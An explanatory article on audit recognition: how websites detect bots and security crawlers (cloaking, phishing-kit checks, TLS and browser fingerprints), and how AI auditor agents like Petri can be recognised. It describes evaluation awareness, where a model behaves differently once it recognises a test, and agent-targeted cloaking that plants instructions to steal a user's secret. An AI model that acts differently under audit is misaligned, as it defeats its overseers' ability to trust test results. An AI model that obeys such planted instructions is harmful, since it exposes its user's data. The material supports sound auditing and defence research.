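# Bot Detection and AI Auditors: How Audited Systems Tell Inspectors from Real Users

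## What it means to recognise an auditor

Auditors of online systems learn how a product treats its users by using it themselves. A researcher might open accounts on a social network and record what appears in the feed, or an AI system might pose as a troubled customer and record what a chatbot advises. Their findings apply to real users only if the system treated the auditor as it treats everyone else. *Audit recognition* means telling an auditor's session apart from a real user's. It lets the *audited party*, whoever runs the system under audit, show the auditor something better than users get.

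Much of what researchers know about audit recognition comes from the web, where site owners have spent more than twenty years separating human visitors from bots, usually for reasons unrelated to audits.

### Bots and bot detection

A web bot is a program that automates what a person would otherwise do on websites. Crawlers are bots that fetch page after page, often to build a search engine's index. *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), the internet standard that sets the rules for robots.txt, defines crawlers as "automatic clients". A site's owner uses a robots.txt file to state which pages crawlers may fetch, though nothing forces a crawler to comply. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorts the newer AI bots by purpose. Some collect training data, some build indexes for AI search, and some fetch a page on demand so that a chatbot can answer a question. *Browsing agents*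 operate a real browser to carry out whole tasks, such as booking a flight.

Bots now appear to send more of the web's traffic than people do. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, which Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote for Cloudflare, puts the non-human share above half. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Its public counter attributed 57.6% of requests to bots in June 2026, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*, well before Cloudflare's chief executive had expected bots to overtake people. Agents that click links and fill in forms still send a small part of bot traffic, but Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the firm HUMAN Security that their traffic grew 7,851% in a year. The traffic totals deserve some caution because a request is one message to a server, not one visitor, and because counts differ. Wang and colleagues cite one that already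 had bots at 51% of web traffic in 2024.

Site owners want to know which visitors are programs because bots post spam, try stolen passwords and click on advertisements that no customer sees. Even a crawler that follows a site's rules uses bandwidth and may bring a publisher no readers. Bot detection means inferring, from whatever a visitor reveals, whether it is a program. Some bots identify themselves. For the rest, a detector relies on signals such as the network address, the *browser fingerprint* (the software and hardware details that a browser discloses) and the *behavioural fingerprint* (the pattern of typing, scrolling, pointing and timing).

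Not every bot is an auditor, and auditors can also be human. Because so much traffic is automated, a site owner who correctly identifies a visitor as a bot learns little about whether it is an auditor. But an owner with something to hide may not need to know. If no bot will ever buy the product or fall for the scam, the owner loses nothing by treating every bot as a possible auditor.

### When the bot is the inspector

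Site owners ordinarily use bot detection to protect their sites from intruding bots. In *cloaking*, the owner uses it to keep a bot sent by a search engine, advertising network or security company to check the page from seeing what visitors see. Google defines cloaking in its spam policies as showing users and search engines different content in order to manipulate rankings and mislead people.

Intent matters to that definition because many honest sites also vary their pages. *Cloak of Visibility*, by Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, sets aside sites that fit a page to a phone's small screen or adapt it to a visitor's country. It focuses on sites that give the crawler entirely different content, and it describes three motives for doing so: ranking higher in search results, getting approval for an advertisement that breaks the advertising network's rules, and delivering malicious software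 to ordinary visitors while security crawlers find nothing.

Ordinary users can also be made to look like inspectors. Phishing sites imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, and many show the fake login page to likely victims but a harmless page or an error to anything resembling a security crawler. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested a browser extension that disguises users as crawlers by altering the details a browser sends with each request, for example by putting the word "bot" into the browser's description of itself. Between November 2020 and July 2021, browsers with the extension visited 160,728 reported phishing addresses, and the disguise kept the phishing page from appearing at 132,247 of them (82.3%). Of 10,000 harmless sites behind commercial security services, 99.84% still loaded.

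The phishers cannot easily fix this, because loosening their checks to win back the disguised users also lets in real crawlers. Any audited party that wants to treat auditors differently faces a similar trade-off, since a stricter test for auditors also catches more real users.

### Two kinds of auditor agent

An *auditor agent* is an AI system that tests another system by using or questioning it, usually while posing as a user. Some auditor agents operate a product through its website or app, as a customer would. Others converse with an AI model in a scenario they have invented, and they leave quite different traces from the first kind.

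Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, audited the social network X as a "black box", meaning that they could see what went into the system and what came out but not how it worked. They used sock puppets, accounts that researchers control and present as ordinary users. A language model decided whether each account would like a post, follow its author, open the replies or move on, based on one of fourteen personas drawn from census and political survey data. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some showed X a different age, gender or location, so that a difference in their feeds could be attributed to that one signal. Over 24 days in November 2024, the share of toxic posts was about 39% higher in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one.

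All of this depended on X taking the accounts for people. The researchers gave them home internet addresses in the right states, human-like pauses and random session times. Even so, verification failures at sign-up reduced the planned 1,120 accounts to 826. If X had recognised the remaining accounts as fake and served them all the same material, the comparisons by age and gender would have come out near zero, just as they would for an even-handed algorithm. Those effects were in fact largely null when the researchers pooled all personas. But the feeds varied sharply with the personas' politics, which is evidence against X having recognised all the accounts and treated them alike.

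A browsing agent can also inspect a site's design. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) sent one to the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to see whether the sites obstruct Californians who ask what data a broker holds on them. The agent followed the request procedure up to submission and completed 81% of the attempts.

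Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Petri, a tool for conversational audits, in October 2025 and first ran it on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 on. In May 2026, Anthropic handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes the roles of the three models that Petri uses. The *auditor* receives a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to test. One seed instruction tells it to play a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it, and to try to win support for destructive plans. The auditor writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) and sends an opening message in which the user has been awake for two days and wants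 to empty a savings account tonight and drive to Nevada. The *target model*, the one under audit, replies. If the scenario gives the target tools, such as a file search, the auditor makes up the result of each call, and no real program runs.

If the target declines to help, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a softer version, perhaps a spontaneous road trip with no mention of savings. The abandoned branch stays in the auditor's context but is removed from the target's. At the end, a third model, the *judge*, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a set of dimensions, with written reasons. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy and signs that the target recognised the test. The judge also rates how plausible the scenario looked, and users should check this score before they trust the others.

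### Who does the recognising

On X, only the company could recognise the auditors. An audit of an AI system has to avoid recognition by both the *provider* and the target model. The provider is the company that operates the model and has access to its accounts, traffic and logs. The target model has access only to a single conversation.

Rollback shows how much these views differ. The target sees only the current branch of the conversation. But when the auditor reaches the model through the provider's service, the provider receives every branch as further requests, and its logs can show one account repeatedly sending the same opening with different continuations, which few real users do. The provider might therefore detect an audit even if every message in it looks genuine. The target can also recognise an audit that the provider misses, if an auditor with an unremarkable account writes a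 scenario that is too contrived.

A remedy for one kind of recognition may therefore do nothing about the other. More natural dialogue may keep the model from recognising a test, for example, but it will not hide a suspicious account from the provider. Which kind matters depends on who runs the audit. When Anthropic applies Petri to its own models, it already knows about the test, so only recognition by the target model can spoil the result. An outside group that tests a commercial model over its public interface has to account for both kinds. If the model's weights are public and the auditors run it on their own machines, no provider is watching.

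### What follows from recognition

Recognising an auditor affects an audit's results only if the system then responds to the auditor differently. Auditors can notice some of these responses but not others, and some are unintended.

The bluntest response is to refuse access. Security barriers such as CAPTCHAs, the challenges that sites set to keep programs out, caused 25.8% of the failures that Sun and colleagues recorded, or roughly one attempt in twenty overall. The researchers chose not to disguise their agent to get past these barriers. The brokers were probably just blocking bots, and nothing suggests that they were hiding from an audit. Meridian Labs likewise warns Petri's users that model providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. The auditor can see a refusal and so knows which results are missing, but the missing results can still skew the findings. If brokers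 that obstruct their users are also quicker to block bots, the sites that the agent got through will look better than the industry as a whole.

An audited party can instead let the auditor in and deliberately give different answers from those real users get. Cloaking is the established example, and an AI provider could do something similar by sending accounts it suspects of auditing to a more cautious model. This is much worse for the auditor, who gets a complete set of results and no sign that they are false.

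A model may also behave differently when audited without anyone at the provider having planned it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as a model's realisation that it is being evaluated, after which it may act differently. Anthropic concedes that a model can often tell from artificial details in the setup that it is being tested, and that researchers then no longer see how it behaves in general. The provider may be as misled as any outsider, so threatening it with penalties for cheating would not help.

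It is not always clear whether a change in behaviour under audit was planned. A company that trains a model heavily on test-like conversations could end up with one that behaves best when a conversation resembles a test, whether or not anyone wanted that. The distinction still matters because an auditor facing deliberate falsification needs to catch whoever is responsible, while one facing an unplanned change mainly needs a more convincing test.

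### Counting the mistakes

No method of recognising auditors is perfect, and three numbers describe how well one works. The *true-positive rate* is the share of auditors it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of real users it flags as auditors. The *base rate* is the share of all sessions that are audits.

Take a provider with 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are audits, a base rate of 0.1%. Let its detector have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The second figure comes from the classifier that Invernizzi and colleagues built for the opposite job, catching sites that cloak, where it means that the classifier wrongly accused nine in every thousand pages that did not. The provider's detector flags 90 of the 100 auditors. It also flags 0.9% of the 99,900 real users, which is 899 people. Only 90 of the 989 flagged sessions, about 9%, are audits. In general:

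share of flagged sessions that are audits = (true-positive rate × base rate) ÷ (true-positive rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

At a base rate of 10%, the same detector flags 9,000 auditors and 810 users, so 92% of its flags are correct. A detector can therefore look excellent on a test set with many auditors, yet most of its flags can be wrong in ordinary traffic. At the base rate of 0.1%, it flags ten real users for every auditor, and they all get the same special treatment. This may matter little to the provider if the treatment is a more careful answer, but a good deal if it is a blocked account.

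## Web cloaking: showing inspectors a different page

A cloaking website has to distinguish inspectors from potential customers before it shows its real page. Much of what outsiders know about how this is done comes from Invernizzi and colleagues, who searched underground forums for cloaking software and obtained the ten most popular packages, priced from $167 to $13,188. Some were simple WordPress add-ons, while others included a customised web server.

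### Following one request

Suppose an advertising network sends a crawler to check the page behind an advertisement for diet pills. The cloaking software first looks for the crawler's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, on a list of known inspectors. Four of the ten products came with such a list, and the rest let the operator upload one. Three of the four lists copied the same subscription service, which cost $350 a year, issued updates twice a day and held 54,166 addresses, most of them used by the crawlers of Bing, Yahoo and Google. The fourth list held almost 52 million addresses. It covered 30 security companies, but also entire hosting companies, internet providers and universities, including MIT, so the software would have treated students there as inspectors.

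If the address isn't on a list, the software may look up who runs the network. Four of the products made a reverse DNS lookup, which returns the name the network's owner has registered for an address. A name containing "google" exposes Google's crawler even at an address it has never used. These network checks work well against inspectors who connect from their employer's machines, and inspectors can't evade them by changing the crawler's software. The checks miss inspectors who use a home or mobile connection. The subscription service also never detected the researchers' crawler, although the crawler visited sites that relied on the service's list.

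Cloaking software next searches the User-Agent, a line of text in which a browser or crawler states its name and version, for words such as "googlebot", "crawler" and "spider". This catches only inspectors who identify themselves, since anyone can change the text. The software then reads the address of the referring page, which is the page the visitor came from. Real customers arrive by clicking the advertisement, so a visitor with no referring page looks like someone who copied the link to inspect it. An inspector can fake this address too if it knows which page to name.

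The remaining checks look at what the visitor does. Three products sent a script to see whether the visitor would run it. This exposes basic crawlers, which download a page's text without running its scripts, but not crawlers that use a full browser. Scripts can also collect a browser fingerprint. Two products treated anyone who returned within 24 hours as an inspector, because crawlers revisit pages. Two set a cookie that expired within minutes and checked for it when the visitor clicked through to the next page. Many crawlers arrive without the cookie because they save links for later or pass them to another machine, but a crawler that clicks immediately in the same session passes the check.

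The software then chooses which page to show. Information Security Buzz, a trade publication, calls the harmless one the "white page" and the real one the "black page". The white page may be a bland article or an error message. In the phishing kits (ready-made packages for building phishing sites) that Zhang and colleagues studied, a match on any single check hid the real page, so an inspector had to pass every check to see it.

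### Comparing what different visitors get

A site that hides its real page from inspectors must still show it to somebody. Researchers therefore visit the same address while posing as different kinds of visitor and compare the pages they receive. Pages without cloaking also change between visits, as news updates and advertisements rotate, which makes cloaking harder to detect.

For *Cloak and Dagger* (2011), Wang, Savage and Voelker built a crawler called Dagger to look for cloaking in search results. From March to August 2011 they searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for trending topics every four hours and for drug-related terms every day, and followed the top 100 results. Dagger visited each page posing as a user who had clicked the search result, as Google's crawler, and as a user who had not come from the search engine.

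Dagger first discarded the approximately 90% of pages whose text was nearly the same for the person and the crawler. It then compared the person's page with the excerpt in the search results, because the excerpt comes from the copy the search engine's real crawler received. For pages that still looked suspicious, it compared their underlying structure, because an honest site changes its structure much less often than its words.

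On average, 9.4% of Google's results for the drug-related terms were cloaked, against 7.7% on Yahoo and 4.0% on Bing. Google's figure was 61% for "viagra 50mg canada" but only about 1.1% for trending topics in the first two months, so estimates of how common cloaking is depend heavily on the search terms used. When the researchers checked a sample of 317 flagged Google results by hand, they found that 29 were harmless, though even these gave crawlers and people different content. The visit without a referring page helped distinguish malicious cloaking from other cloaking. Sites that checked only the User-Agent were mostly not malicious, while those that also checked the referring page nearly always were.

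Dagger used the name of Google's crawler but did not connect from Google's network, so a site that checked addresses could tell it was not Google. Wang and colleagues argued that this hardly mattered. Such a site could send the fake crawler a harmless page, but that page would still differ from the one a person received. Or it could send the scam page, at the risk of exposing the scam to a security company. They tested 20,000 cloaked results and found that more than half checked for Google's addresses, yet Dagger had detected all of them. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because the sample consisted of pages already known to cloak. Dagger would have missed a site that showed the fake crawler its scam page, because the two copies would match. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017) criticises earlier detectors for missing cloaking based on addresses.

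Invernizzi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, could send some visitors from Google's own network. They used eleven kinds of visitor, from a simple program using the name of Google's crawler to a phone browser on an American mobile network. Each kind visited every page three times to measure how much the page changed on its own. A classifier compared the text, images, structure, screenshots, topics and network requests across visitors. The researchers trained and tested it on 75,079 pages from popular websites, which they presumed honest, and 19,867 pages from shops selling counterfeit luxury goods.

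The classifier labeled 95.5% of the pages correctly, though calling every page honest would have been right for 79%. It missed 18% of the counterfeit shops, but some of those had closed or did not cloak. When the visitors were reduced to a desktop browser, a phone browser and Google's crawler, the rate of false accusations stayed fairly low, but the share of cloakers missed roughly doubled.

On 135,577 new pages, the classifier flagged as cloaked 11.7% of search results for luxury brands and 4.9% of advertisements for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps. These are high-risk categories, so neither figure represents search results or advertising in general. If the error rates from the test carried over to advertisements, about one in six flagged advertisements would not be cloaked. The classifier would also miss about as many cloaked ones, so the true rate would still be close to 4.9%.

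### Fooling the ad reviewer

Invernizzi and colleagues also estimated which checks the cloaking sites relied on. For each check, they left out the kinds of visitor that could pass it and looked at how the detector's results changed.

| What the site checked | Cloaked search results | Cloaked advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the visitor runs scripts | 22.4% | 49.6% |
| Whether the address or User-Agent is Google's | 14.3% | 20.7% |
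| Whether the visitor has clicked on the page | 10.6% | 18.0% |
| Whether there is a referring page | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Whether the visitor uses a mobile device | 4.9% | 8.5% |

Scripts and clicks mattered more in advertising than in search. Advertisers also switched pages less conspicuously. About 61% of cloaked advertisements changed the page's content in place, against 22% of cloaked search results. Many search cloakers instead redirected visitors to a different address, which a detector can trace. *Cloaker Catcher* found that cloaked advertisements mainly led to illicit services, whereas search cloakers mostly wanted to make money from the traffic.

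The published counts of cloaked advertisements are old, but cloaking software is still sold. Information Security Buzz describes services that are advertised to marketers as traffic security tools and that criminals on underground forums discuss using to protect fake banks and cryptocurrency scams. One service analyses more than 900 parameters per visit, including page load speed and the visitor's device, though that number doesn't show how often the service is right. Prices start at about $100 a month, so an advertiser can now hide from reviewers without any technical skill.

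*Cloaker Catcher* proposes using real customers' browsers to catch cloaking, as do Invernizzi and colleagues. In one version, a search engine or advertising network attaches a compact summary of the page its crawler saw to each link, and the customer's browser warns if the page it receives is very different. In another, the browser sends a summary back for the network to compare. A cloaker cannot avoid this check without also hiding its page from customers. But page summaries can reveal private information, frequently updated pages cause false alarms, and a malicious user could send false reports to get a competitor's page removed.

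### What gives a crawler away

The operator of a security crawler cannot easily tell which checks the crawler fails, because a cloaked page looks like any other harmless page. *PhishPrint* (Acharya and Vadrevu, 2021) measured this from the website's side. Over ten weeks in early 2020, the researchers reported 18,532 web addresses as phishing to 23 security crawlers. These included Google Safe Browsing, which supplies the phishing warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, and the scanner in Microsoft's Outlook e-mail service. Every address led to the same harmless website, but the researchers gave each address to only one crawler, so they could usually tell whose crawler was visiting. The website recorded each visitor's network address, request details, and a fingerprint based on its installed fonts and on how it drew two hidden images.

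Nearly all the crawlers could run a simple script, but only 35% of the visited URLs received even one visit from a browser that could run the full fingerprinting code, which all common browsers could run. Some crawlers gave inconsistent details, such as Windows in the User-Agent and Linux in the browser's own settings. Others always came from the same network. Outlook's scanner, for example, used 535 IP addresses, all on Microsoft's network.

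The crawlers' worst weakness was their browser fingerprints. The crawlers used 15,394 network addresses but only 204 fingerprints. Google Safe Browsing visited from 619 network addresses in 83 countries with only two fingerprints. For 99% of the web addresses visited, a site that stored crawlers' earlier fingerprints could have recognised every visit. Operators had evidently worked hard to vary where their crawlers connected from but had done little to vary their browser fingerprints.

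To test whether these weaknesses mattered, the researchers built imitation phishing pages. Google's blocklist caught the six uncloaked pages in just over three hours, and all the browsers tested blocked them within about ten and a half hours. Another twenty pages exploited the weaknesses to hide from the crawlers. Eighteen of them stayed up for the full month of monitoring, although the researchers reported each page to all 23 crawlers every day for two weeks. Human volunteers on the site PhishTank identified one of the other two, and a domain registrar took down the last after an abuse report of unknown origin.

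The same checks wrongly hid the test page from 21% of 1,150 ordinary volunteers, mostly because a volunteer's browser had the same fingerprint as a crawler. A phisher can probably accept losing a fifth of the victims if the site then lasts for weeks instead of hours, but an audited party that needs to keep its customers might not accept turning away that many of them.

Some operators improved their crawlers after Acharya and Vadrevu told them of the results, so the 2020 figures may no longer hold. *Nothing to see here!*, a study presented at the hack.lu security conference in 2024, re-examined how far fingerprinting exposes security crawlers. It also surveyed security analysts about their awareness of cloaking, and examined how attackers can hinder a later investigation by telling the victim's browser not to store a copy of the page.

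A newer approach, *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025), uses a language model to adapt a crawler's address, browser details and other features to the kind of victim a suspicious site seems to target. A fixed disguise can fail even if it is convincing, because a site meant for phone users in one country may hide its phishing page from a desktop browser in another.

Crawlers can also get a misleading picture when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Beyond the Crawl* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic, 2025) compared automated crawls with real people's browsing to find websites that fingerprint browsers. The crawls missed 45% of the fingerprinting sites that people encountered. Bot detection was one reason, but the crawlers also could not log in and did not perform the actions that trigger some fingerprinting scripts.

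### Disguising users as inspectors

Zhang and colleagues disguised users as crawlers instead of improving the crawlers. Their browser extension, Spartacus, adds a suspicious word to the User-Agent and removes the referring page. Honest sites keep working mainly because the extension leaves the browser's real name and version in place. These sites use the User-Agent to choose a layout and generally look for bots in other ways, such as by watching for accounts that view huge numbers of products. Of 629,843 harmless sites, only 0.48% blocked the disguised browser or showed it a different layout.

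Phishing sites are much less selective about which visitors they hide from. Of 2,933 phishing kits, 96.5% contained checks on the visitor's address, User-Agent or referring page. Adding the word "bot" to the User-Agent made 720 of 725 cloaking sites hide their phishing page. A browser extension can therefore protect users by making them look like bots. Changing only the User-Agent worked at 4,028 of 4,905 phishing sites, while removing only the referring page worked at 16. In another test, the researchers left the browser unchanged but connected through Amazon's cloud, and 89% of 8,474 sites hid the phishing page. The extension leaves cloud routing off by default because whoever runs the relay could monitor the user's browsing.

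Spartacus does nothing against phishing sites that show everyone the same page, but ordinary crawlers catch those sites most easily. The researchers compared the extension with Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, a service that runs many security scanners, on 45,526 phishing addresses. The existing services detected 46.8% within five days, the extension alone protected users from 89.8%, and together they covered 99.8%.

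Those results come from a period when phishers had no particular reason to guard against disguised users. If many people installed the extension, phishers could hide only from visitors whose User-Agent exactly matched a known crawler's, though a real crawler could then get in by changing a few characters. They could also put a CAPTCHA in front of the phishing page, though some victims would lose patience, or move their checks into scripts that run in the visitor's browser, where changing the User-Agent may not help. *PhishParrot* cites a study of 112,005 phishing sites in which the share using such scripts had already risen from 23.3% to 33.7% over 14 months in 2018 and 2019.

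### Cloaking aimed at AI agents

Cloaking aimed at AI agents can reverse the phisher's method by showing people and conventional security crawlers a normal page and the agent a page written to mislead it. Zychlinski (2025) argues in *A Whole New World* that agents are easy to detect because many use the same automation tools, connect from cloud networks or openly identify themselves. An agent may treat text on the misleading page as an instruction and act on it with its user's permissions.

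Zychlinski tested this on a small documentation website with a separate version for agents, which asked for a secret stored on the user's computer. The attack worked on a coding assistant with each of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This shows the attack was possible in 2025, but the test used one purpose-built site and three models that newer ones have since replaced, so it provides little evidence of how often the attack succeeds today. Suggested defences include varying agents' fingerprints, removing hidden text from pages, and having a component with few permissions read the page so that the component that makes decisions never sees the raw text.

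People who use an AI agent can't easily notice cloaking, because they see only the agent's answer, while someone who clicks on a cloaked search result at least sees the scam page. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared the pages that the 10,000 most popular websites served to an ordinary Chrome browser and to an AI agent. The two visitors were identical except that the second one's User-Agent named ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page for someone. Both received the same page on 74% of sites. The named agent received a different page on 5% and was refused on 21%.

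Ordinary changes between visits could easily have obscured the 5%, so the researchers visited each page as Chrome before and after the agents, and once more at a random point in between. This extra visit served as a control, because an agent's name could not have caused any difference it showed. A simple comparison flagged the control on 7.2% of sites, about as often as it flagged the agents. The researchers then raised the threshold until it flagged the control on fewer than 1% of sites. The method still found 97% of the differences they had planted on test pages.

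Refusal was much more common than substitution. Content written specifically for agents was rare, although reports from 2026 describe sponsored text and a defamatory biography that only AI visitors received. A few intermediary companies were responsible for most of the refusals, and 88% of the refusals did not appear in the sites' robots.txt files, so an audit that relied on those files would have missed them.

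The name itself caused the refusals. Sites turned away visitors using AI names 18% to 28% of the time, an unfamiliar research bot 5.7% of the time and a browser calling itself Firefox 0.5% of the time. Proof of identity helped a good deal. When Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's own page fetcher request a sample of pages from one of the company's published addresses, sites served it 77% of the pages they had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. An auditor agent that declares itself as AI but cannot prove who sent it may therefore lose access to about a fifth of popular sites. The main comparison varied only the name, so the 5% would not include a site that recognised automation from the visitor's software or behaviour, because that site would have treated both visits alike.

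## How websites recognise automated browsers and AI agents

Chen and colleagues changed only the name a visitor gave. A site can also use details that visitors reveal unintentionally, because every visit passes through several pieces of software and most of them leave traces on the server.

### From the network address to the mouse

The server learns the visitor's IP address first. The site's owner can use a reputation service to check whether the address belongs to a home connection or a data centre, and whether anyone has reported abuse from it. This check does nothing against an agent that runs on its user's own computer, because the agent and the user share an address. It works better against agents that run on a company's servers, though not always. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that 88% of the addresses of OpenAI's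 ChatGPT Agent belonged to data centres. The figure was 1% to 2% for the cloud versions of Skyvern and Browser Use, two other browsing agents, which sent their traffic through home connections in the United States.

Next, the browser and the server agree on how to encrypt the connection, in a step called the TLS handshake. It opens with an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods, protocol versions and extensions the browser supports. The list depends on the program's networking code, so Chrome, Firefox and a simple download script send different lists. JA4, a widely used fingerprinting method, condenses the message into a short code that a site can compare with those of known programs. An agent that operates an ordinary copy of Chrome usually has the same code as a person using Chrome, so JA4 is better at detecting simple scripts than agents. ChatGPT Agent was an exception. Its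 handshake offered 28 encryption methods, more than most of the other tools, and JA4 alone identified it every time.

The request for the page then arrives with HTTP headers, which are short lines of text about the browser and the request. They include the visitor's preferred language and the User-Agent, which gives the browser's brand and version. Chrome repeats the brand and version in a newer format called "client hints". Automated browsers often run *headless*, meaning without a visible window. Unless someone changes the settings, automated headless Chrome puts the word "HeadlessChrome" in both the User-Agent and the client hints.

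Once the page has loaded, its scripts can query the browser about the screen size, fonts, processor and permissions. The browser property navigator.webdriver exists to show that software is controlling the browser. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, recorded what scripts looked up on 7,944 popular sites. On 34% of the sites, scripts checked navigator.webdriver, and on 46% they looked for at least one trace whose only use is to detect automation. Many scripts still checked for discontinued automation tools.

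Scripts can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. This evidence takes longer to collect than the other kinds, because the site must wait for the visitor to act.

These last two layers do not apply to an auditor agent that questions a chatbot through an API, because it has no screen, fonts or mouse. The provider can still check the address, the handshake, the headers, and the timing and content of the requests. Most of the high detection rates in the studies below depend on browser and behaviour signals, so they do not carry over to these audits.

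### Contradictions between the layers

An unusual value is weak evidence of automation, because some people have unusual computers. A contradiction between values is much stronger evidence, because in an ordinary browser a single installation produces the handshake, the headers and the answers to scripts, so they agree. Anyone who disguises an automated browser by changing one detail has to find and change every other detail that depends on it.

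*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found several agents with inconsistent headers. In 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, the User-Agent did not match the client hints. The User-Agent usually named Microsoft's Edge browser, while the client hints contained "HeadlessChrome". Browser Use's headers looked more convincing at first sight, but 89% of its requests broke the rules for a group of headers that describe why a browser is fetching something. One such violation would be to mark a request for an image inside a page as though no page had led to it, which no real browser does.

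Behaviour can contradict the browser fingerprint too. *FP-Agent*, a study of seven browsing agents by Wang and colleagues, found that ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V instead of Cmd+V. The agent also reported 13 processor cores whichever operating system it named. Fayolle and colleagues recorded the same core count and screen size in separate tests, so these details probably come from OpenAI's service rather than one laboratory's set-up.

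Real users can also produce contradictions, as anyone with the Spartacus extension does. A site that blocked every mismatch would therefore turn away some people who had only installed a privacy or security tool.

### Six agents at nine protected sites

Fayolle and colleagues tested how well existing barriers stop AI agents. In January and February 2026, they sent six agents to fill in a short form on nine protected copies of a small website and one unprotected copy. The site generated a new code for each visit, and each submission had to include it to show that the agent had used the live page and not a stored copy.

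Seven of the copies had one barrier each: a robots.txt file, a filter for known bot names, Google's reCAPTCHA v3 (which scores visitors in the background), the Prosopo CAPTCHA, Anubis (which makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page loads), Cloudflare's Turnstile check, and Cloudflare's free bot-blocking settings. The other two copies both had the robots.txt file and the name filter. One also had Prosopo and Anubis, and the other also had the two Cloudflare products.

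| Agent and setting | Single barriers that stopped it | Combined sites passed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None | 2 of 2 |
| Claude for Chrome, with Sonnet 4.5 | None | 2 of 2 |
| Claude for Chrome, with Opus 4.5 | Prosopo | 1 of 2 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Turnstile | 1 of 2 |
| Skyvern | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo | 1 of 2 |
| Browser Use, on a local computer | Prosopo | 1 of 2 |
| Browser Use, stealth mode | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, Cloudflare settings | 0 of 2 |
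| Crawl4AI | Prosopo, Cloudflare settings | 0 of 2 |
| Crawl4AI, stealth mode | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, Turnstile | 0 of 2 |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected" mode | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo | 1 of 2 |

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, passed every barrier with both Claude models the researchers tried. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, also passed every barrier with Sonnet 4.5, but with Opus 4.5 it found the right part of the Prosopo challenge and failed to click on it. The robots.txt file, the name filter and Anubis stopped none of the AI agents.

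Some of these barriers might work better against other visitors. Cloudflare's free settings let even undisguised download scripts through, apparently because the scripts connected from a university network with a good reputation. An auditor who rents a server in a data centre may have more trouble getting through.

A website can recognise an agent that gets past its barriers. Fayolle and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify, from a visit's traces, which tool made the visit or whether a person did. The best-documented classifier was right 60% of the time using the IP address and network owner alone, 45% using the TLS handshake, 93% using the browser fingerprint and 99.3% using everything together. The site's owner could therefore have let OpenClaw in and still known what it was, which is all an audited party would need to falsify an audit.

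The 99.3% may not hold outside the experiment, because all the human visits came from two Linux laptops, on which the researchers used Chrome and Firefox. The locally run agents used the same laptops, so the classifier could not separate them from people by hardware, which made that part of the test fairly demanding. The cloud agents were easier to identify. Skyvern, for instance, was the only visitor using Microsoft Edge, which identified it in the experiment but would not distinguish it from other Edge users on a public website. The test shows that each agent leaves consistent traces, but not how many ordinary visitors a site would wrongly flag by looking for them.

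### Why stealth modes backfired

Crawl4AI and Browser Use both offer stealth modes meant to hide automation. Crawl4AI passed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile in its default mode but failed both in stealth mode, although it then got past the Cloudflare settings that had blocked it in default mode.

The likely reason is that the disguise created contradictions that made the browser look less like a real person's. Crawl4AI replaced the version number in its User-Agent with an older one, but the browser still gave scripts the real version. Its stealth mode also added a referring page that the visitor had not come from, and it reported a permission setting with a value that browsers don't normally use.

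Browser Use's ordinary cloud version connected mostly from home IP addresses, but its stealth mode connected from data centres, and the reputation service flagged 98% of those addresses for abuse. Fayolle and colleagues could not tell whether this was a mistake in the company's set-up. They found no notable difference between the two modes' browser fingerprints, so the stealth mode's failure is weak evidence about whether disguising a browser works, and mostly shows that a bad address can outweigh everything else.

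### Typing, scrolling and pointing

The best evidence in *FP-Agent* was behaviour, which Fayolle and colleagues did not look at. For that study, Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each: Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

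Most of the agents entered text without typing it. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted it, and Claude for Chrome normally filled a whole field in one step without pressing a key. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus did press keys, but on average only about 5, 10 and 1 milliseconds apart, respectively. A person typing 60 words a minute takes around 200 milliseconds per key. When the researchers told the agents to type without pasting, only Claude for Chrome changed its method, and its keystrokes were then less than a millisecond apart. The students typed more slowly and far less regularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last.

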